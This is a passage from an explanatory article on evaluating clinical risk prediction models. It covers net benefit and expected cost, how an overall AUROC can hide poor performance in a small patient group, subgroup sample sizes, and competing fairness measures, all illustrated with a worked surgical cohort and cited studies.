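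That reply works less well when the curves cross within the range, as they do for the prostate marker. In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) warn that averaging net benefit over the range to get a single figure assumes a true positive is worth the same at every threshold. In prostate screening, younger men may have a lower threshold partly because they have more years of life to gain from an early diagnosis. A true positive is then worth more at low thresholds, and a plain average would undervalue it. Researchers who need a single figure have to specify the costs themselves for each group of patients.

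### A fixed number of places

A hospital with few places may not be able to treat everyone whose predicted risk is above its threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues modelled lung cancer screening with data from nearly half a million people in UK Biobank, a British health study. At the usual risk threshold of 1.5%, their models selected just under 5% of people for a scan. If the programme could scan only 3% or 1% of people, it would need a higher threshold than the harms and benefits alone would justify.

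Under a cap, every model flags the same number of patients, so the model whose flagged patients include the most events has the highest net benefit, whatever the weight on false alarms. Ranking therefore decides which model to use, and the objection is correct on that point. Net benefit can still be used to measure how much benefit is lost because of the cap. With correct probabilities, the 500 patients at highest risk in the worked cohort would include about 130 of the deaths, for a net benefit of 0.011. That is only slightly below the 0.0117 from flagging 1,146 patients, because most of the patients left out are close to the threshold and stand to gain little on balance.

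Calibration also matters if places are plentiful. A hospital with 3,000 places should leave many of them empty, and it needs accurate probabilities to know when to stop filling them.

### High risk and large benefit

The derivation gives every true positive the same value, but treatment doesn't always help the highest-risk patients most. Suppose a consultant's presence cuts the risk of death by a tenth for a patient at 10% risk, but by only a hundredth for a patient at 60% risk who is dying of advanced disease. The first patient's risk falls by 1 percentage point and the second's by 0.6, although a risk model ranks the second patient far higher.

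Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues partly address this by multiplying net benefit by the treatment's relative risk reduction, which they set at 0.58 for a diabetes prevention programme and 0.20 for lung screening. If extra care prevented a fifth of the deaths among flagged patients, the worked cohort's net benefit of 117 per 10,000 patients would fall to the equivalent of 23 lives saved. Their method allows a different treatment effect and threshold for each patient group, but it still assumes that benefit rises with risk within a group.

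This objection is the hardest to answer, because data on predictions and outcomes cannot show what a treatment does. A positive net benefit means the flagged patients were at high enough risk to justify the action, if the action works as the threshold assumes. Vickers and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors may not follow the threshold, as when an anxious doctor orders a biopsy despite a low predicted risk. They suggest using impact studies alongside net benefit to measure how a model changes decisions and patients' outcomes.

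### Why the values are small

Net benefit can never exceed the event rate, which is 0.022 in the worked cohort, so a net benefit of 0.0117 is larger than it looks. Dividing it by the event rate gives a standardized net benefit of 0.53, which means the model achieves about half the net benefit of perfect predictions. Van Calster and colleagues report disagreement about standardizing. It sets the maximum at 1, which makes populations easier to compare, but some decision scientists object that there is less to gain when an event is rarer.

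Vickers and colleagues argue that the ranking of strategies by net benefit matters more than the size of the differences, just as a merchant choosing between two deals takes the more profitable one even if the difference is small. This holds when obtaining the predictions involves no expense or harm. If a model requires a scan, and doctors would do at most 30 scans to find one cancer even if scans were perfectly accurate, researchers should subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the model's net benefit.

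The test tradeoff, which is the reciprocal of a difference in net benefit, helps with the same judgement. Using the original model gains one net true positive for every 86 patients assessed. Replacing it with the corrected competitor would gain one more for about every 410 patients, which may not be worth it if the competitor requires an expensive blood test.

### Expected cost

Expected cost adds up the harm from both errors instead of subtracting one from the benefit. If a missed death costs 0.95 and a false alarm 0.05, a ratio of 19 to 1, then the worked cohort's expected cost per patient is

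0.95 × 52/10,000 + 0.05 × 978/10,000 = 0.0098.

Treating nobody would have an expected cost of 0.0209, and treating everyone 0.0489. At the same threshold, net benefit equals *π* − expected cost/(1 − *t*), so the model with the lower expected cost always has the higher net benefit. Millard and colleagues prove this for Brier loss, which is twice the expected cost above. Averaging Brier loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the Brier score.

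The measures diverge when researchers choose the threshold from the data. In the version that Van Calster and colleagues describe, the user sets the costs and then finds the threshold with the lowest expected cost. When a missed cancer was treated as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for ADNEX was 6% rather than 10%, because its predictions were too low. This version would give the uncorrected competitor in the worked cohort the same score as the corrected one, since both rank patients identically.

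Expected cost in this form shows what a hospital could achieve with a well-chosen cut-off, while net benefit shows what it gets by using the predicted probabilities unadjusted. Millard and colleagues suggest drawing both on the decision curve, where the gap between them is the benefit available from recalibration alone.

### Four items to report

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, Van Calster and colleagues call four items essential:

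- The AUROC, for discrimination.
- A calibration plot, which they recommend drawing as a smoothed curve.
- A measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve.
- A plot of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for patients with and without the event. For ADNEX, it shows that most benign tumours had very low predicted risks, while the risks for malignant ones were spread much more widely.

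They also ask for confidence intervals wherever possible, except on measures of utility, where statisticians disagree about whether to report them. One argument for leaving them out is that a hospital has to choose some strategy, and the one with the highest estimated net benefit is the best choice however uncertain the estimate. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty. For the worked cohort, the 95% interval around the model's net benefit of 0.0117 runs from about 0.009 to 0.014, so its advantage over treating nobody is unlikely to be due to chance.

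## How an overall AUROC can hide a failing group

All four items can look good for the whole cohort while the model fails in group B, because nine in ten patients are in group A. The AUROC is especially insensitive to a small group because it counts pairs of patients.

### Four kinds of pair

Each pair consists of a patient who died and a survivor, and either can come from either group. The table divides the worked cohort's 2,151,600 pairs by which group each patient comes from. The values in the last column are calculated from each group's sensitivity and false-positive rate, using the usual bell curves.

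| Patient who died | Survivor | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1,587,600 | 73.8% | 0.93 |
| B | A | 352,800 | 16.4% | 0.86 |
| A | B | 172,800 | 8.0% | 0.93 |
| B | B | 38,400 | 1.8% | 0.86 |

The overall AUROC is the average of the last column, weighted by the shares:

0.738 × 0.93 + 0.164 × 0.86 + 0.080 × 0.93 + 0.018 × 0.86 = 0.92.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, prove that the AUROC splits up in this way for any number of groups. A small group's own pairs carry little weight because their share of all pairs is the group's share of deaths multiplied by its share of survivors. B has 18.2% of the deaths and 9.8% of the survivors, so its own pairs are 1.8% of the total. A group with 2% of each would have 0.04%.

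Suppose B's own AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.50, no better than chance, while the AUROCs for the other three kinds of pair stayed the same. The overall AUROC would drop by 0.018 × 0.36, or about 0.006. This drop would be hard to detect because the margin of error around the overall figure is ±0.025.

This is an extreme case, because a model that cannot rank B's patients against each other will usually misrank them against A's patients too. Two other failures are more realistic. In one, the model keeps B's patients in the right order but gives them all lower risks, perhaps because their records list fewer of their illnesses. It then flags only 12 of B's 40 deaths instead of 24. In the other, the model gives B's patients who die the same spread of risks as survivors, and flags only 4 of the 40 deaths.

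| | Worked cohort | B's risks all too low | B ranked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths flagged in B, out of 40 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Overall AUROC | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| AUROC within A | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| AUROC within B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| B's deaths above A's survivors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A's deaths above B's survivors | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Group-level AUROC for A | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
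| Group-level AUROC for B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The overall AUROC falls in both cases, but a reader who saw only the final figure would have no reason to worry, because many published models for death after surgery have an AUROC of 0.85 or less. However, this model misses nine in ten deaths in group B.

### AUROC within each group

The simplest remedy is to calculate the AUROC separately for A and B. This exposes the random ranking in the last column, because B's AUROC falls to 0.50. It does not detect the failure in the middle column, because lowering every risk in B preserves the order within B. B's AUROC therefore stays at 0.86, even though the number of deaths flagged halves.

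### AUROC across groups

Kallus and Zhou therefore propose the cross-group AUROC (xAUC), the probability that a random patient from one group who had the event has a higher predicted risk than a random patient from the other group who did not. Any two groups have two xAUCs, which diverge to 0.70 and 0.98 in the middle column. The direction of the gap shows which group's predicted risks are too low relative to the other's.

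Kallus and Zhou used a logistic regression to predict coronary heart disease within ten years for 4,658 people in the Framingham study, a long-running American study of heart disease. The AUROC was 0.768 among men and the same among women. But men who developed the disease ranked above women who did not in 79.5% of pairs, whereas women who developed it ranked above men who did not in only 73.7%. If a clinic offered preventive care to the people with the highest scores, more women who needed it would lose their place to a man who did not.

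Such a gap can arise even when the predicted risks are accurate. Men develop coronary disease more often at these ages, so an accurate model gives them higher risks on average, including the men who stay healthy. Kallus and Zhou warn that, when event rates differ, treating the gap as a problem assumes that patients with the same outcome should face similar chances of being misranked, whichever group they belong to.

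In the worked cohort, if every predicted risk were correct and the AUROCs within the groups were still 0.93 and 0.86, B's deaths would rank above A's survivors in about 94% of pairs, because B has the higher death rate. A's deaths would rank above B's survivors in about 85%. The actual figures are 86% and 93%, so the gap is in the opposite direction, which suggests that the model's risks for B are too low relative to those for A. A cross-group gap therefore needs to be compared with the gap that correct risks would produce, which is not usually zero.

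### One figure per group

Three groups require nine figures, three within groups and six across them, and ten groups require a hundred. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single figure for each group instead. This group-level AUROC is the share of correctly ranked pairs among all pairs that include at least one patient from the group. For B, there are 564,000 such pairs, of which only 7% are within B.

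The group-level AUROC for B drops in both of the failures above. It is a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group figures, so it adds no information to the full set, but it can reveal a misplaced group without a large table.

Averaging can also let errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose A and B have the same event rate and each has an AUROC of 0.90. If the model then lowers all of B's risks until B's deaths rank above A's survivors in only 78% of pairs, A's deaths will rank above B's survivors in 96%. The two cross-group figures will differ by 0.18, but B's group-level AUROC will fall by only about 0.03. A's group-level AUROC can also fall even if A's predictions haven't changed, because the two groups share all the cross-group pairs.

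Wang and colleagues tested their measure on PREVENT, a set of American equations that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They used the health records of 166,088 people, of whom 1.8% had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. They also calculated a version of the measure for outcomes over time, in which the person who has the event earlier should have the higher predicted risk.

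| Group | AUROC within the group | Group-level AUROC | Group-level figure for outcomes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.775 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.767 |

The AUROCs within each group are almost identical. The group-level AUROC separates Hispanic and Asian people from the rest, as Wang and colleagues intended, and by this measure the equations perform worst for them. But by the group-level measure for outcomes over time, the equations perform best for them. The results also reverse for people with public insurance, whose group-level AUROC is 0.825 but whose value on the measure for outcomes over time is 0.630.

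This may be because the two versions count different pairs. The version for outcomes over time compares a person who had an event only with people whose follow-up lasted longer. If follow-up differs between groups, the mix of the two kinds of cross-group pair also differs, and the two kinds can have very different values. Anyone who finds an unusual group-level figure should check the cross-group figures behind it before deciding which group is worse off. Wang and colleagues also caution that their measure does not capture calibration and is very uncertain for small groups.

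### When an accurate model performs unequally

A model can have a lower AUROC in one group without being worse for that group, because patients are harder to rank when their risks are closer together. This is why the two hospitals had AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.64 despite perfect predictions.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examine this problem for performance measures in general. They consider an ideal model, which returns the true probability of the event given the information it has. They ask whether it would perform equally well in every group under various assumptions about how the groups differ. None of their scenarios guarantees equal performance on every measure.

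Two of the scenarios parallel van Amsterdam's distinction between prognosis and diagnosis, with patient groups in place of hospitals. It is therefore reasonable to expect equal AUROCs across groups from some diagnostic models, if they do not use group membership, but not from most prognostic models.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much of the gap between a group's result and the overall result comes from differences in patients' characteristics. Researchers weight the whole test population to match the group's characteristics, recalculate the performance measure, and compare it with the group's actual result. If B's AUROC is 0.86 and the weighted population's is also 0.86, the characteristics account for the whole gap between B and the overall figure of 0.92.

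Even with such a result, the model may be at fault. It may predict badly for a certain type of patient because its training data included few of them. If these patients are common in group B, B's AUROC will be low, but so will the AUROC of the weighted population, which also contains many of them. The gap will then appear to come from patients' characteristics, although a better model could have narrowed it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also assume that the data represent the intended patients and record outcomes correctly. If hospitals record a smaller share of group B's complications, for example, both the raw and weighted comparisons are unreliable.

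### An intensive-care audit

Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve*, tested a model that predicts death in hospital within 30 days of admission to intensive care, using data from the first six hours. Among 9,806 patients in Boston held out of the training data, 10.6% died and the AUROC was 0.897. The calibration gap in the table is the average predicted risk minus the death rate, in percentage points.

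| Age | Patients | Death rate | AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | 1,968 | 5.8% | 0.955 (0.942–0.968) | +0.4 |
| 50–64 | 2,842 | 8.9% | 0.901 (0.881–0.918) | 0.0 |
| 65–79 | 3,156 | 11.4% | 0.878 (0.860–0.895) | −0.5 |
| 80 and over | 1,840 | 17.1% | 0.853 (0.829–0.875) | −0.3 |

The AUROC falls steadily with age, and the difference between the youngest and oldest patients is too large to be due to chance. Ismukhamedova and colleagues flagged the oldest group because its AUROC was more than 0.03 below the overall value, but the average predicted risk for these patients was almost exactly right.

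Part of the explanation may be that age was by far the most influential predictor. Age helps the model rank an 85-year-old above a 30-year-old, but hardly helps it rank patients of similar age. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the youngest group also covers a limited range of ages. Younger patients in intensive care may divide more clearly into those recovering from something routine and those who are desperately ill, whereas nearly everyone over 80 is at substantial risk. The model may also lack information that matters more in old age, such as frailty or a decision to limit treatment.

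Weighting the population by its characteristics cannot answer the question here, because no patient under 80 has the age of a patient over 80. The weighted population would consist only of the over-80s, and the gap would disappear however well or badly the model performed. A better check is to compare 0.853 with the AUROC expected among patients over 80 if every predicted risk were correct. The same comparison is used when a model is tested at a new hospital.

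The results by race show the opposite pattern. The AUROC was 0.906 for Black patients and 0.914 for patients of other or unknown race, both above the overall figure. But the average predicted risk was 2.4 percentage points too high for Black patients, 7.7% of whom died, and 3.0 points too low for patients of other or unknown race, 16.7% of whom died. The standard error of each death rate is about 0.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these errors. Anyone who checked only AUROCs would have worried about the over-80s and missed the errors in both of these groups.

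### What 40 deaths can show

Hispanic patients in the same audit had an AUROC of 0.878, which was above the audit's limit of 0.867, so they were not flagged. But there were only 348 of them, about 28 of whom died, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.808 to 0.937, so their true AUROC could easily be below the limit.

Group B's AUROC of 0.86 is also imprecise. With 40 deaths, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.93. The gap between A and B is 0.07, with an interval from just below zero to 0.15. This difference is not significant by a conventional test (*p* = 0.07), but the data are compatible with a gap twice as large.

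Researchers often treat a non-significant difference in AUROC between groups as evidence that a model performs equally well in both. Cox, Panagides and colleagues (2022), in *Risk stratification with explainable machine learning for 30-day procedure-related mortality*, studied patients who had a narrowed leg artery treated through a catheter. Their model for death within 30 days had an AUROC of 0.75 in a test set of 5,037 patients, 47 of whom died. The AUROC was 0.77 for white patients and 0.70 for non-white patients. DeLong's test, a standard test for comparing AUROCs, gave *p* = 0.322, and Cox and colleagues concluded that the model performed "equally well" in both groups.

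A difference of 0.07 with *p* = 0.322 implies a standard error of about 0.07 and a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.21. The model might rank non-white patients slightly more accurately than white patients, or much less accurately. With 47 deaths divided between the groups, the test had little chance of detecting any but a very large gap.

Other figures in the study need checking. The *p*-values for men and women are identical to those for older and younger patients, for both death and readmission, so one set is probably a copying error. Sensitivity for death is 77% overall but 62% in white patients and 67% in non-white patients, which is impossible if the study used the same threshold for everyone.

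Significance tests can mislead in the other direction too. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared the performance of another model for deaths in intensive care across patient groups. Its AUROC was 0.89 for white patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.97 for Hispanic patients. The gap of 0.03 between white and Black patients was statistically significant, while the gap of 0.08 between Hispanic and white patients was not. Black patients made up 9% of the data and Hispanic patients only 3%, which probably explains much of the difference in significance.

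Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, studied the same effect in artificial data, where they knew the truth. They simulated 16 diseases and 15 ways of dividing patients into groups, and counted how often each division produced a significant gap in error rates. The rank correlation between this count and the size of the gap was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable in the data. They point out that an audit that finds no gap looks the same whether none exists or the group was too small to show it.

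Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the number of events in each group and a confidence interval for the difference in AUROC. Cox and colleagues could then have written that the AUROC was 0.07 lower for non-white patients, but that the true difference might be anywhere from 0.21 lower to 0.07 higher.

In very small groups, a 95% interval can be too narrow. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports simulations in which standard 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time in groups of fewer than about 100 patients. In the paper's own data, only 57 of 156 groups were large enough for an adequately powered comparison.

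### How many patients each group needs

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) treat the early minimum of 100 to 200 events as only a starting point. They recommend setting a target precision for each performance measure, then calculating the sample size from the expected event rate, AUROC and spread of predicted risks. In their example, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC should have a total width of at most 0.1. *powerROC* (2025), an online calculator for AUROC studies, recommends the same limit.

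Researchers usually do these sample-size calculations for the whole population, but they can also do them for each group. If B's AUROC is 0.86 and its death rate is 4%, a confidence interval for the AUROC that is 0.1 wide requires about 1,400 patients from B by the formula that Riley, Snell and colleagues use, or about 2,200 by the more conservative Hanley–McNeil formula. Those samples would include about 56 and 87 deaths, respectively, compared with 40 in group B of the worked cohort.

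Comparing two groups takes more data because both AUROCs are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC difference of 0.07 between groups A and B, the hospitals would need about 25,000 patients in the same proportions, including 100 deaths in B. For a difference of 0.05, they would need about 49,000 patients.

Measuring calibration takes even more patients. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of surgery for ovarian cancer, calculates that testing a future model at a death rate of 2% would require 18,839 patients to estimate the O:E ratio with a confidence interval 0.2 wide. That number is the same whether the AUROC is 0.7 or 0.8. At B's death rate of 4%, the same precision would take about 9,200 patients from B alone.

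Nobody knows in advance how many events a group will have. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) allows for this by treating the future results as uncertain. Researchers can choose a sample size that makes the interval narrow enough on average, or one that gives a high probability, such as 90%, that it will be narrow enough. The second option is safer for a small group, where a few more or fewer events make a large difference to the interval's width.

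Group size also matters when researchers develop a model. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) considered a model for acute kidney injury. The usual criteria, which concern the population as a whole, called for at least 511 patients. The researchers calculated that with 795 patients, the 95% interval around each patient's predicted risk would be 13 percentage points wide on average for white patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients. A sample that meets the overall criteria can therefore still leave predictions for Asian patients very uncertain.

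TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for prediction models, recommends checking how well predictions perform in subgroups. The second part of *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, on outcomes over time, notes this recommendation and advises researchers to estimate the precision for each group before collecting data.

The AUROC within a small group B depends only on B's patients, so hospitals can add patients from B without enlarging the whole study in proportion. They could test the model on every available record from B and a random sample from A, but they would then need to weight the records to restore the groups' true proportions when calculating the overall AUROC.

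## Fairness measures: predicted risk, errors and benefit by group

Even with enough records from group B, the hospitals have to decide what to compare. A fairness measure is a number that compares a model's predictions, errors or benefit between groups of patients. Under most such measures, a model counts as fair if one quantity, such as sensitivity, is the same in every group. The model in the worked cohort passes some of these tests and fails others.

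### Six tests on one cohort

The last column divides the smaller value by the larger one. The figures for calibration use the same bell curves as before.

| Measure | What has to be equal | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of patients flagged | 11.4% | 12.0% | 0.95 |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Predictive equality | False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
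| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | 80%, 10% | 60%, 10% | 0.75, 1.00 |
| Predictive parity | PPV | 14% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Calibration within groups | Death rate at any given predicted risk (here 5%) | about 3% | about 8% | about 0.4 |

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, is often judged by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law that the lower selection rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. The cohort passes, with a ratio of 0.95. But statistical parity does not depend on which patients die, so the hospitals would still pass if they flagged 12% of group B at random. A perfect model would flag exactly the patients who die, 2% of group A and 4% of group B, and would fail with a ratio of 0.5.

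Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) made both objections in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds instead. In lending, their main example, equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. In the worked cohort, it means that patients who will die have the same chance of being flagged in every group. The model fails this test and therefore also fails equalized odds.

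PPV is higher in group B because the model flags patients from B only when their true risk is quite high. This doesn't mean that the model works better there. Among patients with a predicted risk of 5%, about 8% die in B and 3% in A. Among patients without a flag, 1.8% die in B and 0.5% in A.

Which of these gaps is unfair depends on what a flag leads to. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, argue that fairness concerns apply only to "polar" decisions, where people generally prefer one prediction to the other. A place in critical care is an example if there are too few beds for everyone who would benefit. In criminal justice, a high-risk label usually brings a penalty. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum sentence and all others the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference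 in sentence between two groups is then the difference in their false-positive rates multiplied by the range of sentences. The same reasoning applies to a flag that brings extra care, but with sensitivity in place of the false-positive rate. Among patients who die, those in group A are 20 percentage points more likely to have had a consultant in the operating theatre.

### Why the tests conflict

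A model that passed all six tests would be ideal, but simple counting rules this out in most cases. In a group of *N* patients, there are *N* × *π* × sensitivity true positives, and (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each of them. The number of false positives is also *N* × (1 − *π*) × false-positive rate. Equating the two counts gives

false-positive rate = *π*/(1 − *π*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

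The false-positive rate is 0.0204 × 6.125 × 0.80, or 10%, in group A and 0.0417 × 4 × 0.60, also 10%, in group B. The first factor, the odds of the event, is about twice as large in B, so if PPV and sensitivity were the same in both groups, the false-positive rate would have to be about twice as high in B. The table shows the value each of these three measures would take in B if the other two matched those in A.

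| Group B | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Matches A on sensitivity and false-positive rate | 80% | 10% | 25% |
| Matches A on sensitivity and PPV | 80% | 20% | 14% |
| Matches A on false-positive rate and PPV | 39% | 10% | 14% |

Chouldechova derived this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high-risk. The score's developer replied that its PPV was the same for both groups. Both claims were correct, because the groups reoffended at different rates. In data on 6,150 defendants in Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal PPVs made some imbalance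 in the error rates unavoidable.

The conflict disappears if the event rates are equal. An earlier draft, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), also specifies that the conflict arises only when the PPV and the event rate lie strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if every flag is correct, the PPV is 1 and the false-positive rate is zero in both groups. Sensitivity can then be equal too, even if the model misses half the deaths.

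### The same conflict for predicted risks

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without using a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in a strict form: among patients with a predicted risk of 5%, 5% have the event in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: patients who have the event have the same average predicted risk in each group.
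- Balance for the negative class: the same is true of patients who do not have the event.

To see the conflict, let *y* be the average predicted risk of patients with the event and *x* that of patients without it. The average for the whole group is *πy* + (1 − *π*)*x*. In a calibrated group this must equal the event rate *π*, so

*x* = *π*/(1 − *π*) × (1 − *y*).

If *y* is 20% in both groups of the worked cohort, *x* has to be 1.6% in A and 3.3% in B. Both *x* and *y* can be equal across the groups only if the event rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with *y* at 1 and *x* at 0. This holds however the risks are produced, so it applies to both a surgeon's estimates and a model's.

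Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of these exceptions. They measure closeness by absolute differences, which makes the conflict look small when outcomes are rare. The death rates of 2% and 4% differ by only two percentage points, and the survivors' average predicted risks of 1.6% and 3.3% differ by only 1.7. But survivors in B have about twice the average predicted risk of those in A, and many more of them would be above a 5% threshold.

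Relaxing calibration does not necessarily make it compatible with equalized odds. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, consider a weaker condition, that the difference between the groups' average predicted risks equals the difference between their event rates. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the difference in average risk is the difference in event rates multiplied by *y* − *x*. The two differences are equal only if *y* − *x* is 1, which again means perfect prediction. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose another relaxation, spanning, which a model can satisfy together with equalized odds in non-trivial cases. But such a model cannot be calibrated in both groups, and a hospital that acts at a predicted risk of 5% needs calibration.

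### Correcting the risks in each group

The hospitals could recalibrate the model separately in A and B, so that a predicted risk of 5% means a 5% death rate in both. This leaves the ranking of patients within each group unchanged. The table shows the expected results at the 5% threshold, again calculated from the bell curves.

| | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths flagged | 144 of 180 | 24 of 40 | 132 of 180 | 29 of 40 |
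| Survivors flagged | 882 | 96 | 580 | 172 |
| Share of patients flagged | 11.4% | 12.0% | 7.9% | 20.1% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 73% | 73% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 6.6% | 17.9% |
| PPV | 14.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 14.5% |
| Net benefit per 10,000 patients | 108 | 189 | 112 | 202 |

Recalibration raises net benefit in both groups and makes sensitivity equal, although the equality is a coincidence of these numbers. However, the ratio of flagging rates falls from 0.95 to 0.39, far below four-fifths, and the false-positive rate is now nearly three times as high in B as in the other group. An auditor who looked only at these two measures would conclude that recalibration had made the model less fair.

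### The case for equalized odds

Kleinberg and colleagues explain that balanced errors are appealing because people with the same outcome should receive comparable treatment whichever group they belong to. For example, a patient who is going to die should not be more likely to be missed because they belong to group B.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that requiring equalized odds gives developers a reason to collect better data on small groups and improve prediction for them. A perfect model always satisfies the condition, and more accurate models can meet it more easily, but a model that works well only for the majority fails. Anyone with the predictions, outcomes and group labels can check the condition without access to the model. However, these data cannot show why error rates differ, and Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with different causes can produce identical data.

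They also describe how to adjust a finished model by using different thresholds for each group and, where necessary, some randomization. In the worked cohort, the model ranks patients in B less well, so B's ROC curve is below A's and no threshold gives B a sensitivity of 80% with a false-positive rate of 10%. To achieve equalized odds at B's current rates, the hospitals would have to ignore some of A's flags at random until sensitivity in A fell to 60%. They would then miss 36 more deaths in A and find no more in B.

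Critics call this levelling down, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues consider such strict equality inadequate for health care. The objection is convincing against forcing a model to satisfy equalized odds, but much weaker against comparing the two error rates, because the gap in sensitivity shows that patients in B are missed more often. Requiring only equal opportunity would also do less harm. Lowering B's threshold until its sensitivity reaches 80% would find eight more deaths and raise about 138 more false alarms. That is about 17 false alarms for each additional death found, fewer than the 19 that are acceptable at a 5% threshold.

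### Subgroup net benefit

Ordinary net benefit is a poor measure of which group is better off. At the 5% threshold it is 0.0108 in A and 0.0189 in B, although the model misses twice as large a share of deaths in B as in A. Net benefit cannot exceed the event rate, so its maximum is higher in the group with the higher death rate. If the hospitals treated nobody, net benefit would be zero in both groups, even though patients in B would die at twice the rate of patients in A.

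Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues trace this to a term that drops out when net benefit is derived. With *c* for the value of a false negative and *d* for that of a true negative, the average value per patient when nobody is treated is *d* − (*d* − *c*)*π*. This is the same for every model, so leaving it out does not affect comparisons between models. But it differs between groups. They restore it and set *d* to 1 and *c* to 0, which gives

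subgroup net benefit = 1 − *π* + *λ* × net benefit.

Here *λ* is the treatment's relative risk reduction. A group scores 1 if nobody has the event and nobody is treated unnecessarily, and 0 if everyone has the event and nobody is treated. The table gives results per 10,000 patients for the worked cohort.

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary net benefit | 108 | 189 | −81 |
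| Subgroup net benefit, nobody treated | 9,800 | 9,600 | 200 |
| Subgroup net benefit, model used, *λ* = 1 | 9,908 | 9,789 | 119 |
| Subgroup net benefit, model used, *λ* = 0.2 | 9,822 | 9,638 | 184 |

When the measure includes the event rate again, it correctly shows that group B is worse off. The model narrows the gap, but only slightly if extra care prevents a fifth of deaths. Even a perfect model would then leave a gap of 160, because most of the difference comes from the death rates and the limits of treatment.

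For the same reason, subgroup net benefit can make a flawed model look good. Here the gap narrows even though the model misses two in five deaths in B. The shortfall is visible in standardized net benefit, which is 0.54 in A and 0.47 in B.

### Diabetes and lung cancer

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues first applied their measure to a model that selects people for a diabetes prevention programme when their five-year risk is at least 15%. They used data on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, 94% of whom were white. The table shows subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people for a version of the model that includes ethnicity as a predictor.

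| Ethnic group | Nobody treated | Model used | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The gap between white and Asian people narrowed by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). A version without ethnicity underestimated the risk of Asian people, and their subgroup net benefit was 32 lower (16 to 49). Sending a random 5% of people to the programme also narrowed the gap, by 25, but only because the unnecessary referrals left both groups worse off. A smaller gap is therefore evidence of improvement only if the values themselves go up.

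For the lung cancer screening model, people were divided into fifths by how deprived their area was. Screening at the usual 1.5% threshold raised subgroup net benefit in the most deprived fifth by 5.0 per 10,000 and narrowed the gap with the least deprived fifth from 42 to 38 per 10,000.

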